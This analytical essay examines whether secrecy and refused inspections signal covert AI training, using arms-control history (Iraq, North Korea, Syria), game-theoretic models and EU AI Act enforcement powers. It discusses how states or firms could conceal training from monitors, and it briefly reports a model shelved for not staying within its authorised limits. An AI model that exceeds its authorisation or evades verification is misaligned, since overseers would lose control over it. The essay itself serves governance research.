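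One indicator is whether a developer measures and discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. Overlap can inflate the results, much as students do better on exam questions they have already seen. No company discloses this adequately. As in Dye's model, it is hard to tell from outside whether a company has measured the overlap and disliked the answer or has never measured it.

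### Lawful reasons for silence

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for withholding technical details. A competitor that knew which data and methods had worked could skip many expensive experiments. Silence about training data may also protect a company from lawsuits. Wan and colleagues mention Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one copyright case, and a developer being sued for copyright infringement has a strong reason not to list its sources publicly. It might be hiding a breach of copyright law, but that would not be evidence either way about a hidden training run.

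Developers also have to protect their models' weights, which thieves could copy and run without repeating the training. This justifies secrecy about where a company stores the weights and how it guards them, but not obviously about how much computation it used. Still, a firm that tightens its security may become more secretive about everything.

Some knowledge is dangerous to publish. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* said that disclosure should not risk helping others to misuse AI. For some indicators in the index's first edition, a company could earn the point by explaining why it was withholding the information. Such an explanation is easy to fake, but it gives outsiders a claim to question.

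Even an agreement built on mutual monitoring may require secrecy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban both training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that advances towards superintelligence. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel, and the authorities would contain it. The proposal cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and imprisonment. A laboratory could therefore violate the proposed agreement by publishing its most important algorithmic discoveries.

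Governments also have national security reasons for secrecy, and they withhold documents on many subjects unrelated to forbidden projects. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the administration's voluntary framework for testing AI. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later told the nonprofit in writing that it would not produce key documents.

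The nonprofit may have good grounds for complaint, but the refusal is very weak evidence that the US government is secretly developing AI, because the documents concern a publicly known programme. If a rival state such as China withheld similar documents, American officials might be more tempted to read the refusal as a sign of a hidden project. They would need to explain why the same behaviour was stronger evidence in China's case.

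### Models that companies keep internal

A company may finish training a model months before selling it, or never sell it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

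None of these models was covert in the relevant sense, since the public knew that each existed. An observer who counted every unreleased model as a warning sign would flag some of the largest and most closely watched AI companies. Two of those companies held a model back over safety concerns, as many of their critics want them to do.

It is more useful to ask whether the people entitled to know about an internal model know about it than whether the model is on the market. A company with an unreleased model might tell the public nothing but give a regulator full access, or it might announce the model publicly but keep the most alarming test results from everyone outside the company.

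### The argument that firms will want to develop AI in secret

Secrecy is normal today, but that might change. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that AI companies may soon have much stronger reasons to hide their progress. Its author expects an "intelligence explosion" in the next few years, a period in which AI systems do most of the research needed to build better AI systems, so that capabilities improve extremely fast. The author considers it somewhat unlikely, but plausible, that a company would keep one secret.

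Today a company benefits from showing off its best model, because a popular product attracts customers, investors and skilled staff. Once its AI systems can do its research, the company may gain more from using the best model internally than from selling it, and it will need fewer new employees. Publicity also becomes more dangerous, because competitors that learn of the breakthrough may speed up their own work, foreign governments may try to steal the model, and the company's own government may slow the project down or take it over.

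The usual reply is that a project this large could not stay secret. The essay lists the main objections itself:

- Developers may need interactions with customers to train powerful models.
- Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway, which weakens a government's reason for hiding the project.
- Hundreds of employees would know, and some of them would talk.
- The computing hardware and its energy supply are hard to hide.
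- Companies need to keep raising money, which is easier when investors can see a successful product.

The essay accepts that these objections make secrecy less likely, but answers several of them. If AI systems do most of the work, far fewer people need to know about it. The hardware doesn't need to be hidden either, because a data centre that serves ordinary customers looks very similar to one that runs internal research. Most of the construction would also have happened before the explosion began.

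Money is a harder problem. The essay extrapolates a cost between $70 million and $2 trillion and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main scenario. It compares this with privately funded projects such as the Gorgon gas development in Australia, which cost $54 billion, and suggests that a company could keep selling weaker models to pay its bills. The comparison supports the claim that private investors can finance something this expensive. But the backers of a gas field know what they are buying, so the comparison gives less support to the idea that investors would fund a project they were told little about.

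One commenter on the essay doubted its premise, arguing that the kind of intelligence explosion it describes requires a sudden jump in capability, and that competition from cheap models that are nearly as good would reduce the value of being ahead. The commenter also said that if only one or two firms could make the breakthrough, outsiders might know which firms to watch. The author replied that progress could be steady inside a company and still look sudden from outside, if the company kept releasing models at the same pace while its internal progress accelerated.

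The essay also says that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. That was reasonable at the time, but the maths manuscripts of October 2026 at least show that a company can do notable research with a model the public cannot use. They are only mild evidence that secrecy will become common, because OpenAI chose to publish the results.

If the essay is right about the motive, an observer should start with a higher estimate of the probability that some leading company is developing AI in secret. But the observer can't identify that company by its silence, because its competitors also have trade secrets and models to protect. In the essay's scenario, the company might not seem unusually quiet, since it would still be selling products and publishing ordinary announcements. It also might not be breaking any rules.

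### Confidentiality and deliberate concealment

Arms control treaties have long distinguished between keeping secrets and obstructing verification. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, and each country checked the other's compliance by national technical means, such as satellites. Article XII forbade them to interfere with each other's monitoring or to use deliberate concealment that impeded it, but did not require them to change their current construction practices. The Soviet Union could therefore keep working under the roofs of its existing factories, but it could not deliberately conceal a forbidden radar from American satellites.

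The two countries applied a similar test in SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that they signed in 1979 but never brought into force. Either side could encrypt the flight data that its missiles transmitted during trials, except where encryption impeded verification of the treaty. The START I treaty later required the parties to share almost all of this data, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for monitoring AI chips.

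Their draft agreement applies the same distinction to AI. Article X requires the body collecting information from member states to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. It also forbids each party to interfere with the others' national technical means, or to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Under this article, a laboratory could keep its customer list and product plans confidential, but a state that disguised an undeclared cluster of AI chips would be in breach, even if nobody had yet used the chips for training.

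Concealment of this kind would be a much stronger sign of forbidden training than ordinary secrecy, though it would not prove that the state had carried it out. Verrecchia's model helps explain why. By promising to protect secrets, the agreement makes openness less harmful to compliant parties, so fewer of them have a reason to hide anything from the monitors.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft also requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so that each can check compliance independently. A third country with valuable industrial secrets might reasonably fear disclosure to those two governments more than to anyone else, and so might be reluctant to cooperate even if it had complied with every limit on training.

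Proving that concealment was deliberate may also be difficult. A state might put a data centre underground to protect it from attack, particularly if rivals had threatened to sabotage its AI projects. Satellite images would show just as little as if the state were trying to evade the agreement. One possible test is whether the state declares the site and offers some other way to check what happens there. A state that only wants protection from bombs can usually do both, unlike one that wants to keep the site secret.

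Monitors can also miss chips that nobody has tried to hide. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A university could own an undeclared cluster of 50 chips in an ordinary building because an administrator had not read the rules. The university's state might be responsible for a reporting failure, but the satellites' failure to detect the cluster would not show that anyone had concealed it.

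## When a state refuses inspection: reasons and the record from weapons control

Refusing an inspection is a visible choice, so it can look more revealing than silence about a site that nobody has asked to see. Weapons control has the longest record of such refusals. Some states that refused were hiding forbidden work, but Iraq was still obstructing inspectors years after it had given up its weapons, and North Korea once refused for months to open a tunnel that turned out to be empty.

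### Five kinds of refusal

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation if a compliant state would lose a lot by refusing. This gives a rough ranking of five common kinds of refusal.

Declining to join an agreement is the weakest sign of covert development. The state has broken no promise, and it may dislike the terms or distrust the other members. But staying out becomes more informative as others join. Almost every state that had no nuclear weapons in 1968 eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and promised never to acquire them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that three states never joined and one left, and that all four developed nuclear weapons. If an AI agreement began with six members, observers could infer very little from another state's absence.

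Rejecting proposed terms is only slightly more suspicious. A state may want the agreement and still object to what the inspectors would see.

The significance of delayed or limited access depends on how long the delay lasts and what the state could remove in that time. A week's delay would hardly help a state get rid of thousands of cubic metres of nuclear waste, but it might be ample time to delete computer records.

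Refusing an inspection is more serious once a state has legally agreed to it, because the state risks a formal finding against it and perhaps sanctions. A compliant state therefore needs a much better reason to refuse than it did during the negotiations.

Expelling inspectors is usually the most alarming form of refusal. North Korea did this at the end of 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. A state that has decided to cheat may prefer to expel inspectors first, so that its rivals can't use what the inspectors know to attack it. But a compliant state that expects an attack has the same reason to expel them.

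The order is only a guide, because an hour's delay at the one building that matters could be stronger evidence of concealment than the expulsion of inspectors in the first days of a war.

### What inspectors see besides violations

Inspectors can rarely check for a violation without seeing other things. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off.

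Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period the first state can secretly spend *k* on arming, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. The monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the first state lets inspectors in. A deal rewards the first state for restraint. The state loses the reward if the monitor catches it, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. Let *S* be the largest reward the monitor could offer and *G* the state's gain from having the weapon. Leaving out the discount that the full model applies to later payoffs, the state will keep the deal if:

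(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With invented values of *S* = 20, *G* = 100, *k* = 2 and λ = 0.1, the state would gain 8 on average by cheating. The deal holds only if τ is at least one third. If each attempt were twice as likely to succeed, τ would have to be at least 87.5%.

Inspections thorough enough to reach these levels also reveal weaknesses in the state's defences. Suppose that if τ rose above 60%, the monitor would learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. In the first case, the two sides can settle on any level between 33% and 60%. In the second, no level satisfies both, so the state will refuse inspections even though it would have preferred a deal that kept it safe.

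Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why a state's refusal of inspection terms is a poor guide to its motives, because a state that would honour a safe agreement and one that always meant to cheat could reject the same proposal. This does not imply that states which refuse are innocent. The model assumes that the first state finds arming worthwhile if there is no deal, so a state that rejects inspections goes on to arm when it can. The monitor in the model also never receives a false alarm.

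Some states have refused inspections because they had too little to show. When the great powers discussed general disarmament in the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how weak Britain was, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

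States sometimes cannot accept inspections they proposed themselves. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed that each side's inspectors could visit nearly any missile-related facility at any time. American policymakers later concluded that they couldn't risk letting Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American plants. Negotiators then devised narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor at a missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

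Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, deciding that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Anyone who had read the earlier Soviet refusals as proof of a plan to cheat would have missed two reasons for them, protecting military secrets and avoiding embarrassment. Vaynman's more recent book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), describes how uncertainty caused by domestic political change can help adversaries reach agreements, according to New Books Network's summary, which is another reason not to treat a refusal as permanent.

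Coe and Vaynman had access to British cabinet papers and American records, but records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain. Their account of why the Soviet Union refused inspections early in the Cold War therefore relies more on public statements, which a state planning to cheat could also have made.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

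Daley, in War on the Rocks, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Neither came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the text of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only ones that required intrusive inspections.

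The Soviet Union refused seven visits but offered three, which was compatible with either a fear of spying or a plan to cheat. Each additional visit gave the other side another opportunity to spy, and three visits could still have caught a violator. But a state that planned to cheat might also offer a few visits and hope that the inspectors chose the wrong places.

Better sensors let a monitor learn more from a distance and make fewer visits, but Daley argues in an article published in August 2026 that, combined with AI, they could also make this problem worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to learn about permitted activities from the data a state hands over to prove its compliance. A series of brief reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing capacity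 is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, even a very limited report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready.

A state might also refuse to provide information that looks harmless now, because rivals could store it and learn more from it later with better AI. The remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement in the other country a reason to demand more access, which makes the first state even more reluctant.

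In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis reduces the access needed to reach a given chance of detection, but it also increases what a rival can learn from the access that remains. Daley does not measure either effect, so it is unclear whether refusals would become more common. His remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks no one has shown that this can be done for frontier computing against a determined state.

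### Doubt as a deterrent

A state can also refuse inspectors because they would find nothing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have developed advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. The big power is one of three types, and the small power doesn't know which. A dove won't attack, and a hawk will attack whether or not the small power is armed. An opportunist will attack if it knows that the small power is unarmed, but is usually deterred by an armed opponent.

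Suppose the chances are 40% for a dove, 50% for an opportunist and 10% for a hawk. All the numbers in this example are invented. An attack does 100 units of harm to the small power if it is unarmed and 60 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 4 units and has a 50% chance of success.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power has a 60% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 60. An armed one has a 10% chance and an expected loss of 6. Weapons would therefore reduce its expected loss by 54. The programme has an even chance of achieving that reduction, so its expected benefit is 27, and the small power starts it.

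Now suppose the small power always refuses inspectors. Opportunists can't tell whether it is armed, and some decide not to risk an attack. If the chance of attack settles at 20%, weapons would reduce the expected loss by only 8 (20% of 40). An even chance of saving 8 is worth 4, which equals the programme's cost, so the small power no longer has a strong reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt", and in their model it can substitute for weapons.

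In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed and unarmed states both refuse inspection, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1. If armed states instead invited inspectors in and showed their weapons to deter the opportunists, everyone would know that a state which refused was unarmed, and this arrangement would unravel in the way Grossman and Milgrom described for firms. Armed states refuse because the model includes a small chance that the small power is dangerous enough to share its weapons with terrorists. If the big power takes a display of weapons as a sign that it faces this kind of state, the display could provoke an attack.

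The same model also has an equilibrium in which only armed states admit inspectors. In that case, a refusal means the state has no weapons, the opposite of what most observers would assume. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to believe, so even an observer who knew both states' interests perfectly couldn't be sure what a refusal meant.

The argument depends on the big power being unable to credibly promise to leave an unarmed state alone. If it could make that promise, the small power would have much less to gain from keeping its strength in doubt. Real states may also face several enemies at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a nation with one adversary that would attack if the nation were weak and another that would attack first if the nation were becoming strong. Under some conditions, the nation does best by leaving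 both unsure of its strength.

### Iraq before 1991: a programme behind routine inspections

These theories explain why a compliant state might refuse. Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War is an example of the opposite error, in which observers relax because a violator cooperates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, regularly visited Iraq but missed a secret nuclear weapons programme that, according to the Washington Institute, cost billions of dollars.

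Baker attributes failures like this to the design of the inspections. The IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The discovery that Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon despite the inspections led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

Consent to an inspection is reassuring only if the inspectors can look where a cheating state would hide its work. A state with a secret facility elsewhere can admit inspectors to its declared sites as readily as an honest state can. Honest and cheating states are therefore about equally likely to consent to inspections of declared sites (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so this consent should barely lower anyone's suspicion.

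### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea was the first major test of the IAEA's new approach. It had joined the NPT in 1985, and its agreement to accept IAEA inspections took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the associated waste. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the two did not match, like gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that there was some undeclared plutonium, as well as waste that nobody had shown the inspectors. The samples also indicated that plutonium had been separated several times, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

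The agency then wanted to examine two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen what appeared to be a one-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. At the other site, pictures showed that someone had covered an apparent waste store with earth and planted trees on it. The sites mattered because waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

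North Korea would not let the inspectors take samples at either site. It said both were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme, and it objected to the agency's use of intelligence from another country. The agency offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets. In February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, its first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea refused, citing a joint US–South Korean military exercise and accusing IAEA officials of bias, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

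The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records two findings by the agency's governing board on 1 April. The board found that North Korea had not complied with its inspection agreement, because it had denied access the agreement required. It also found, under Article 19, that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons.

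Article 19 allows the board to report a state to the Security Council without proving that the state has diverted anything. The board must first consider how much assurance the existing inspections provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains that safeguards agreements contain this rule because definitive proof of diversion is likely to be hard to get. Without this rule, a state could avoid consequences by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

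Under the rule, a refusal has consequences but is not treated as an admission of guilt. "We cannot verify that nothing is missing" describes the inspectors' knowledge and can be true of an innocent state. The specific suspicion of hidden plutonium came from the samples, which would have looked just as odd if North Korea had allowed the inspection. Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in such declarations were common and that closer investigation usually cleared them up. The refusal mattered most because it prevented that investigation.

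In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that, according to the IAEA, made it impossible to check whether the fuel was the reactor's first load. In 2002 the IAEA still could not confirm that North Korea's 1992 declaration was correct and complete. North Korea's nuclear test four years later showed that it could build a weapon, but not how much plutonium it had concealed in 1992.

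### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association explains that Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq. It had to declare everything and accept monitoring by the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. The Council linked the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament.

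Suspicion of Iraq was justified in the first years. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on post-war investigations, report that Iraq continued to conceal parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. UN inspectors learned the full extent only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the regime had learned that delaying inspectors for an hour or two would bring nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited military strikes.

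Inspectors left in 1998, and Iraq kept them out until late 2002. Many outsiders thought Iraq could only be obstructing inspections to protect weapons programmes. Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, an essay written as Washington was considering an invasion, claimed that this was the aim of all seven years of trickery. US intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion in 1997, 1999 and 2002. Coe and Vaynman say the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption and were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence, because Iraq was good at hiding things. If analysts expect inspectors to find nothing even in a guilty state, inspections can no longer show that a state is innocent.

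Some people disagreed at the time. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections had succeeded in keeping Iraq's weapons capacity and potential for aggression acceptably low. By then Iraq was admitting inspectors again. Blix, who now led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that January that Iraq was mostly cooperating on access, but he wanted more help answering old questions about its weapons. The US-led invasion began in March.

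The Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Those who had inferred a current arsenal from Iraq's obstruction of inspections were wrong, although they were right that Saddam had not permanently given up on having such weapons.

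Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even though it had no banned weapons to hide. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Saddam was deterring his enemies by leaving them in doubt. They cite a post-war study which found that he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but rejected a proposal to remove all doubt because he thought it would encourage an attack.

Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself from being overthrown. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so anyone who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were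 to his palaces or other sites linked to his security.

This last pattern supports Coe and Vaynman's account over deterrence by doubt, because a bluffing state would have less reason to concentrate its obstruction on the places where its leader slept. It would have been much less helpful to an analyst in 2002 deciding whether Iraq had weapons. If Iraq had had them, it might well have obstructed visits to the same buildings, since the palaces were big enough to hide serious weapons work and the Special Security Office was the obvious organisation to protect it.

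Iraq's earlier lies also made honesty harder. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, uses its title to describe the Iraqi leadership's problem of deciding how much to reveal between 1991 and 2003. Each admission of past cheating could help Iraq's case, but it also proved that the previous declaration had been false. Saddam may not have realised how much he needed to prove. *The Foreign Service Journal* reports that he believed the United States must already know the state of his programmes.

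### Kumchang-ri and Syria

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear reactor or a plutonium separation plant inside a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri. North Korea denied it and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit an American team, and the United States provided more food aid. The team went in May and found miles of unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or separation plant and that, as built, it was poorly suited to either.

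The suspicion about North Korea's tunnels was reasonable given the country's record, but it was wrong about what they contained in 1999. It may still have been right about what North Korea had once planned to put there. A visit resolved most of the suspicion, whereas acting on the refusal would have meant punishing or attacking North Korea over empty tunnels.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was an ordinary military building, and cleared away the ruins. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, but then refused to let them return or examine three other places that seemed connected to the site.

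The inspectors' samples from the single visit contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its board found Syria in non-compliance. Syria allowed sampling at the three related places in 2024, and the IAEA reported in 2025 that it had found traces of processed natural uranium at one of them. As in North Korea, Syria's refusal kept the investigation open, but the strongest evidence of a violation came from satellite images and laboratory analysis.

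### What the cases can and cannot tell an observer

The table separates the two phases of Iraqi obstruction because the same behaviour meant something different in each.

| Case | What the state refused | What outsiders suspected | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No comparable public refusal; inspectors visited declared sites | Too little | A large secret nuclear weapons programme |
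| Iraq, 1991–95 | Full declarations and prompt access | Hidden weapons programmes | Iraq was hiding most of its biological programme and parts of its nuclear one |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Sampling at two undeclared sites | Undeclared plutonium | The amount remained unknown; nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1996–2003 | Access to palaces and security sites, then all inspections until late 2002 | Continuing weapons programmes | No weapons; programmes suspended by 1996, with plans to resume |
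| Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | Access to a tunnel complex, for several months | A hidden reactor or separation plant | Empty tunnels |
| Syria after 2007 | Further visits to the bombed site and access to related ones | A secret reactor | Very likely a reactor; processed uranium at a related site |

Five of the six rows include a refusal, and in three of those the state was probably hiding a violation. That 60% rate can't be treated as the chance that a refusing state is cheating, because these cases are famous for having caused international crises. Refusals that ended quietly, with a delayed visit or a satisfactory explanation, are much less likely to appear in such a list. The table probably also leaves out some programmes that nobody has ever discovered.

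The sample also has only six rows, five of them from Iraq and North Korea. Even an accurate count of refusals would not give a likelihood ratio, because the list leaves out the compliant states that received similar requests.

The cases still show why it matters what confidence is based on. In North Korea in 1992 and in Syria, inspectors had samples that were hard to reconcile with the official story. In Iraq before the invasion, analysts relied heavily on the obstruction and on Iraq's past, and they confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

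### What carries over to AI data centres

The reasons Coe and Vaynman give for refusing inspection apply readily to AI. They expect the trade-off to be worst where the inspected activity takes place in the same building as other secret work, and where the military or security services own the site. A government that trains AI systems in the same halls as its intelligence analysis would have a strong reason to refuse inspectors. Refusal to open a commercial data centre in a country with a free press would usually be more suspicious, because the site would hold fewer such secrets, although its owner would still have trade secrets to protect.

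*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines one obstacle to inspections, the overlap between civilian and military uses. Daley notes that negotiations on inspections for biological weapons also failed because of ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. States could refuse AI inspections for similarly ordinary reasons.

Baker is fairly optimistic that states could overcome the objections. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so asking for the location of a data centre does not seem unreasonable. Baker thinks that inspections of AI chips could become about as acceptable as nuclear inspections if engineers developed secure ways to check the chips without exposing the data and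 software on them. If these methods were developed and worked, they would also make refusals more informative, much as the sensor in the INF talks left the Soviet Union with fewer innocent reasons to object. A state that refused an inspection that could reveal only a breach would have more to explain than one that refused unlimited access.

Deterrence by doubt may apply less well to AI. It protects a state whose rivals would attack if they knew it was weak. Under the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, doubt about a state's progress could attract an attack instead of preventing one. A compliant state would then have a reason to prove how little it was doing. It might still refuse inspection if it believed the inspectors would help its rivals choose targets.

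The biggest difference between nuclear work and AI training is the evidence left afterward. Inspectors could examine North Korean nuclear waste in 1992 and draw conclusions about what had happened in 1990. They found uranium in Syria at a site where Israel had bombed a building and Syria had removed the wreckage. A training run uses a lot of electricity and produces heat, but it leaves no comparable trace on the chips. Once it is over, the state can move the model elsewhere and use the same chips to answer customers' questions.

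Delay would therefore matter much more for AI than it did in most of the nuclear cases. If a state refused access to a data centre for six months and then opened it, inspectors might find ordinary chips doing ordinary work, whatever had happened there in the meantime. The Americans cleared Kumchang-ri by walking through its tunnels and finding no reactor, but a similar visit to a data centre could not clear the state. Inspectors would need tamper-evident records made during those six months, and the parties would have to agree before any dispute began to keep them.

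## When a firm withholds information or access

A firm is subject to courts and regulators, and the law can specify in advance what happens if it refuses an inspection. When a government turns inspectors away, other states can put pressure on it but can rarely force it to open a site.

Suppose a regulator asks an AI company for its records of every large training run in the past year, and the company refuses. The law might let the regulator investigate further by sending more questions or demanding access to the company's models. It might make the refusal an offence, so that the company pays a fine whatever the records contain. Or it might let the regulator presume that the records would have shown a forbidden training run.

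A regulator that presumes guilt when a company withholds records is drawing a conclusion about whether there was a hidden training run. Closer scrutiny leaves that question open, and so does punishing the refusal as an offence, since the regulator then needs to prove only that the company withheld the records. In Britain, drivers who fail to give a breath sample without a reasonable excuse commit an offence whether or not they were drunk. A fine for refusing can therefore be fair even if violators and compliant firms refuse equally often, although a presumption of guilt would then be unreliable.

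### Adverse inference in court

Courts have long used a presumption of this kind, called an adverse inference, in which they draw a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence it could have produced. As in the economics of disclosure, the reasoning is that a party would normally show records that helped its case.

For example, suppose a start-up sues an AI laboratory for training a model on stolen code, and the laboratory refuses a judge's order to produce its training logs. The court may then infer that the logs would have supported the start-up's claim. The details vary between countries, but courts generally consider whether the laboratory controlled the logs, whether it had a duty to produce or preserve them, and whether they were relevant to the dispute.

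Each condition removes an innocent explanation. If a cloud provider holds the logs and won't release them, the laboratory may be as unable to get them as the start-up is. If the laboratory deleted them under a routine policy before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, it broke no duty to keep them. If the missing logs belong to a different model, they may have no bearing on the stolen code. Courts can also limit who sees confidential evidence, which weakens the excuse that the logs contain trade secrets.

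US federal courts add a further condition when a party has lost or deleted electronic records. Since 2015, a judge has had to find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, and wasn't just careless, before telling a jury to presume that they were unfavourable. This inference fills a gap in the evidence but doesn't necessarily decide the case, so the start-up might still have to show that the code belonged to it.

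Criminal courts are much more cautious, because a false alarm can send an innocent person to prison. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to treat a defendant's silence at trial as a sign of guilt. Since 1994, English juries have been allowed to draw some inferences from silence, for instance if a defendant relies on a fact he failed to mention to the police. But they cannot convict on that inference alone.

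Companies have less protection against self-incrimination than people do. In the United States, the constitutional privilege does not cover corporations. The EU's highest court held in *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, that the European Commission could make a company hand over facts and documents but could not make it admit to breaking the law. An AI company that refuses to produce its training records therefore lacks one excuse that an individual would have.

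Outsiders sometimes apply the courtroom reasoning where its conditions do not hold. A journalist or foreign government that gets no reply from an AI company usually has no legal right to one, and cannot protect any secrets the reply would reveal. The US chip rule of November 2026 also differs from the courtroom model, because its presumption counts against the chip supplier, which does not control the data centre's customer records, though it can decline the sale.

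### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on scrutiny and fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The relevant provisions in the Commission's online guide to the Act are *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. They apply to a model's provider, usually the company that developed it.

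| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider is complying | Technical documents and any other necessary information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including its source code |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Compliance with the rules, steps to reduce a serious risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
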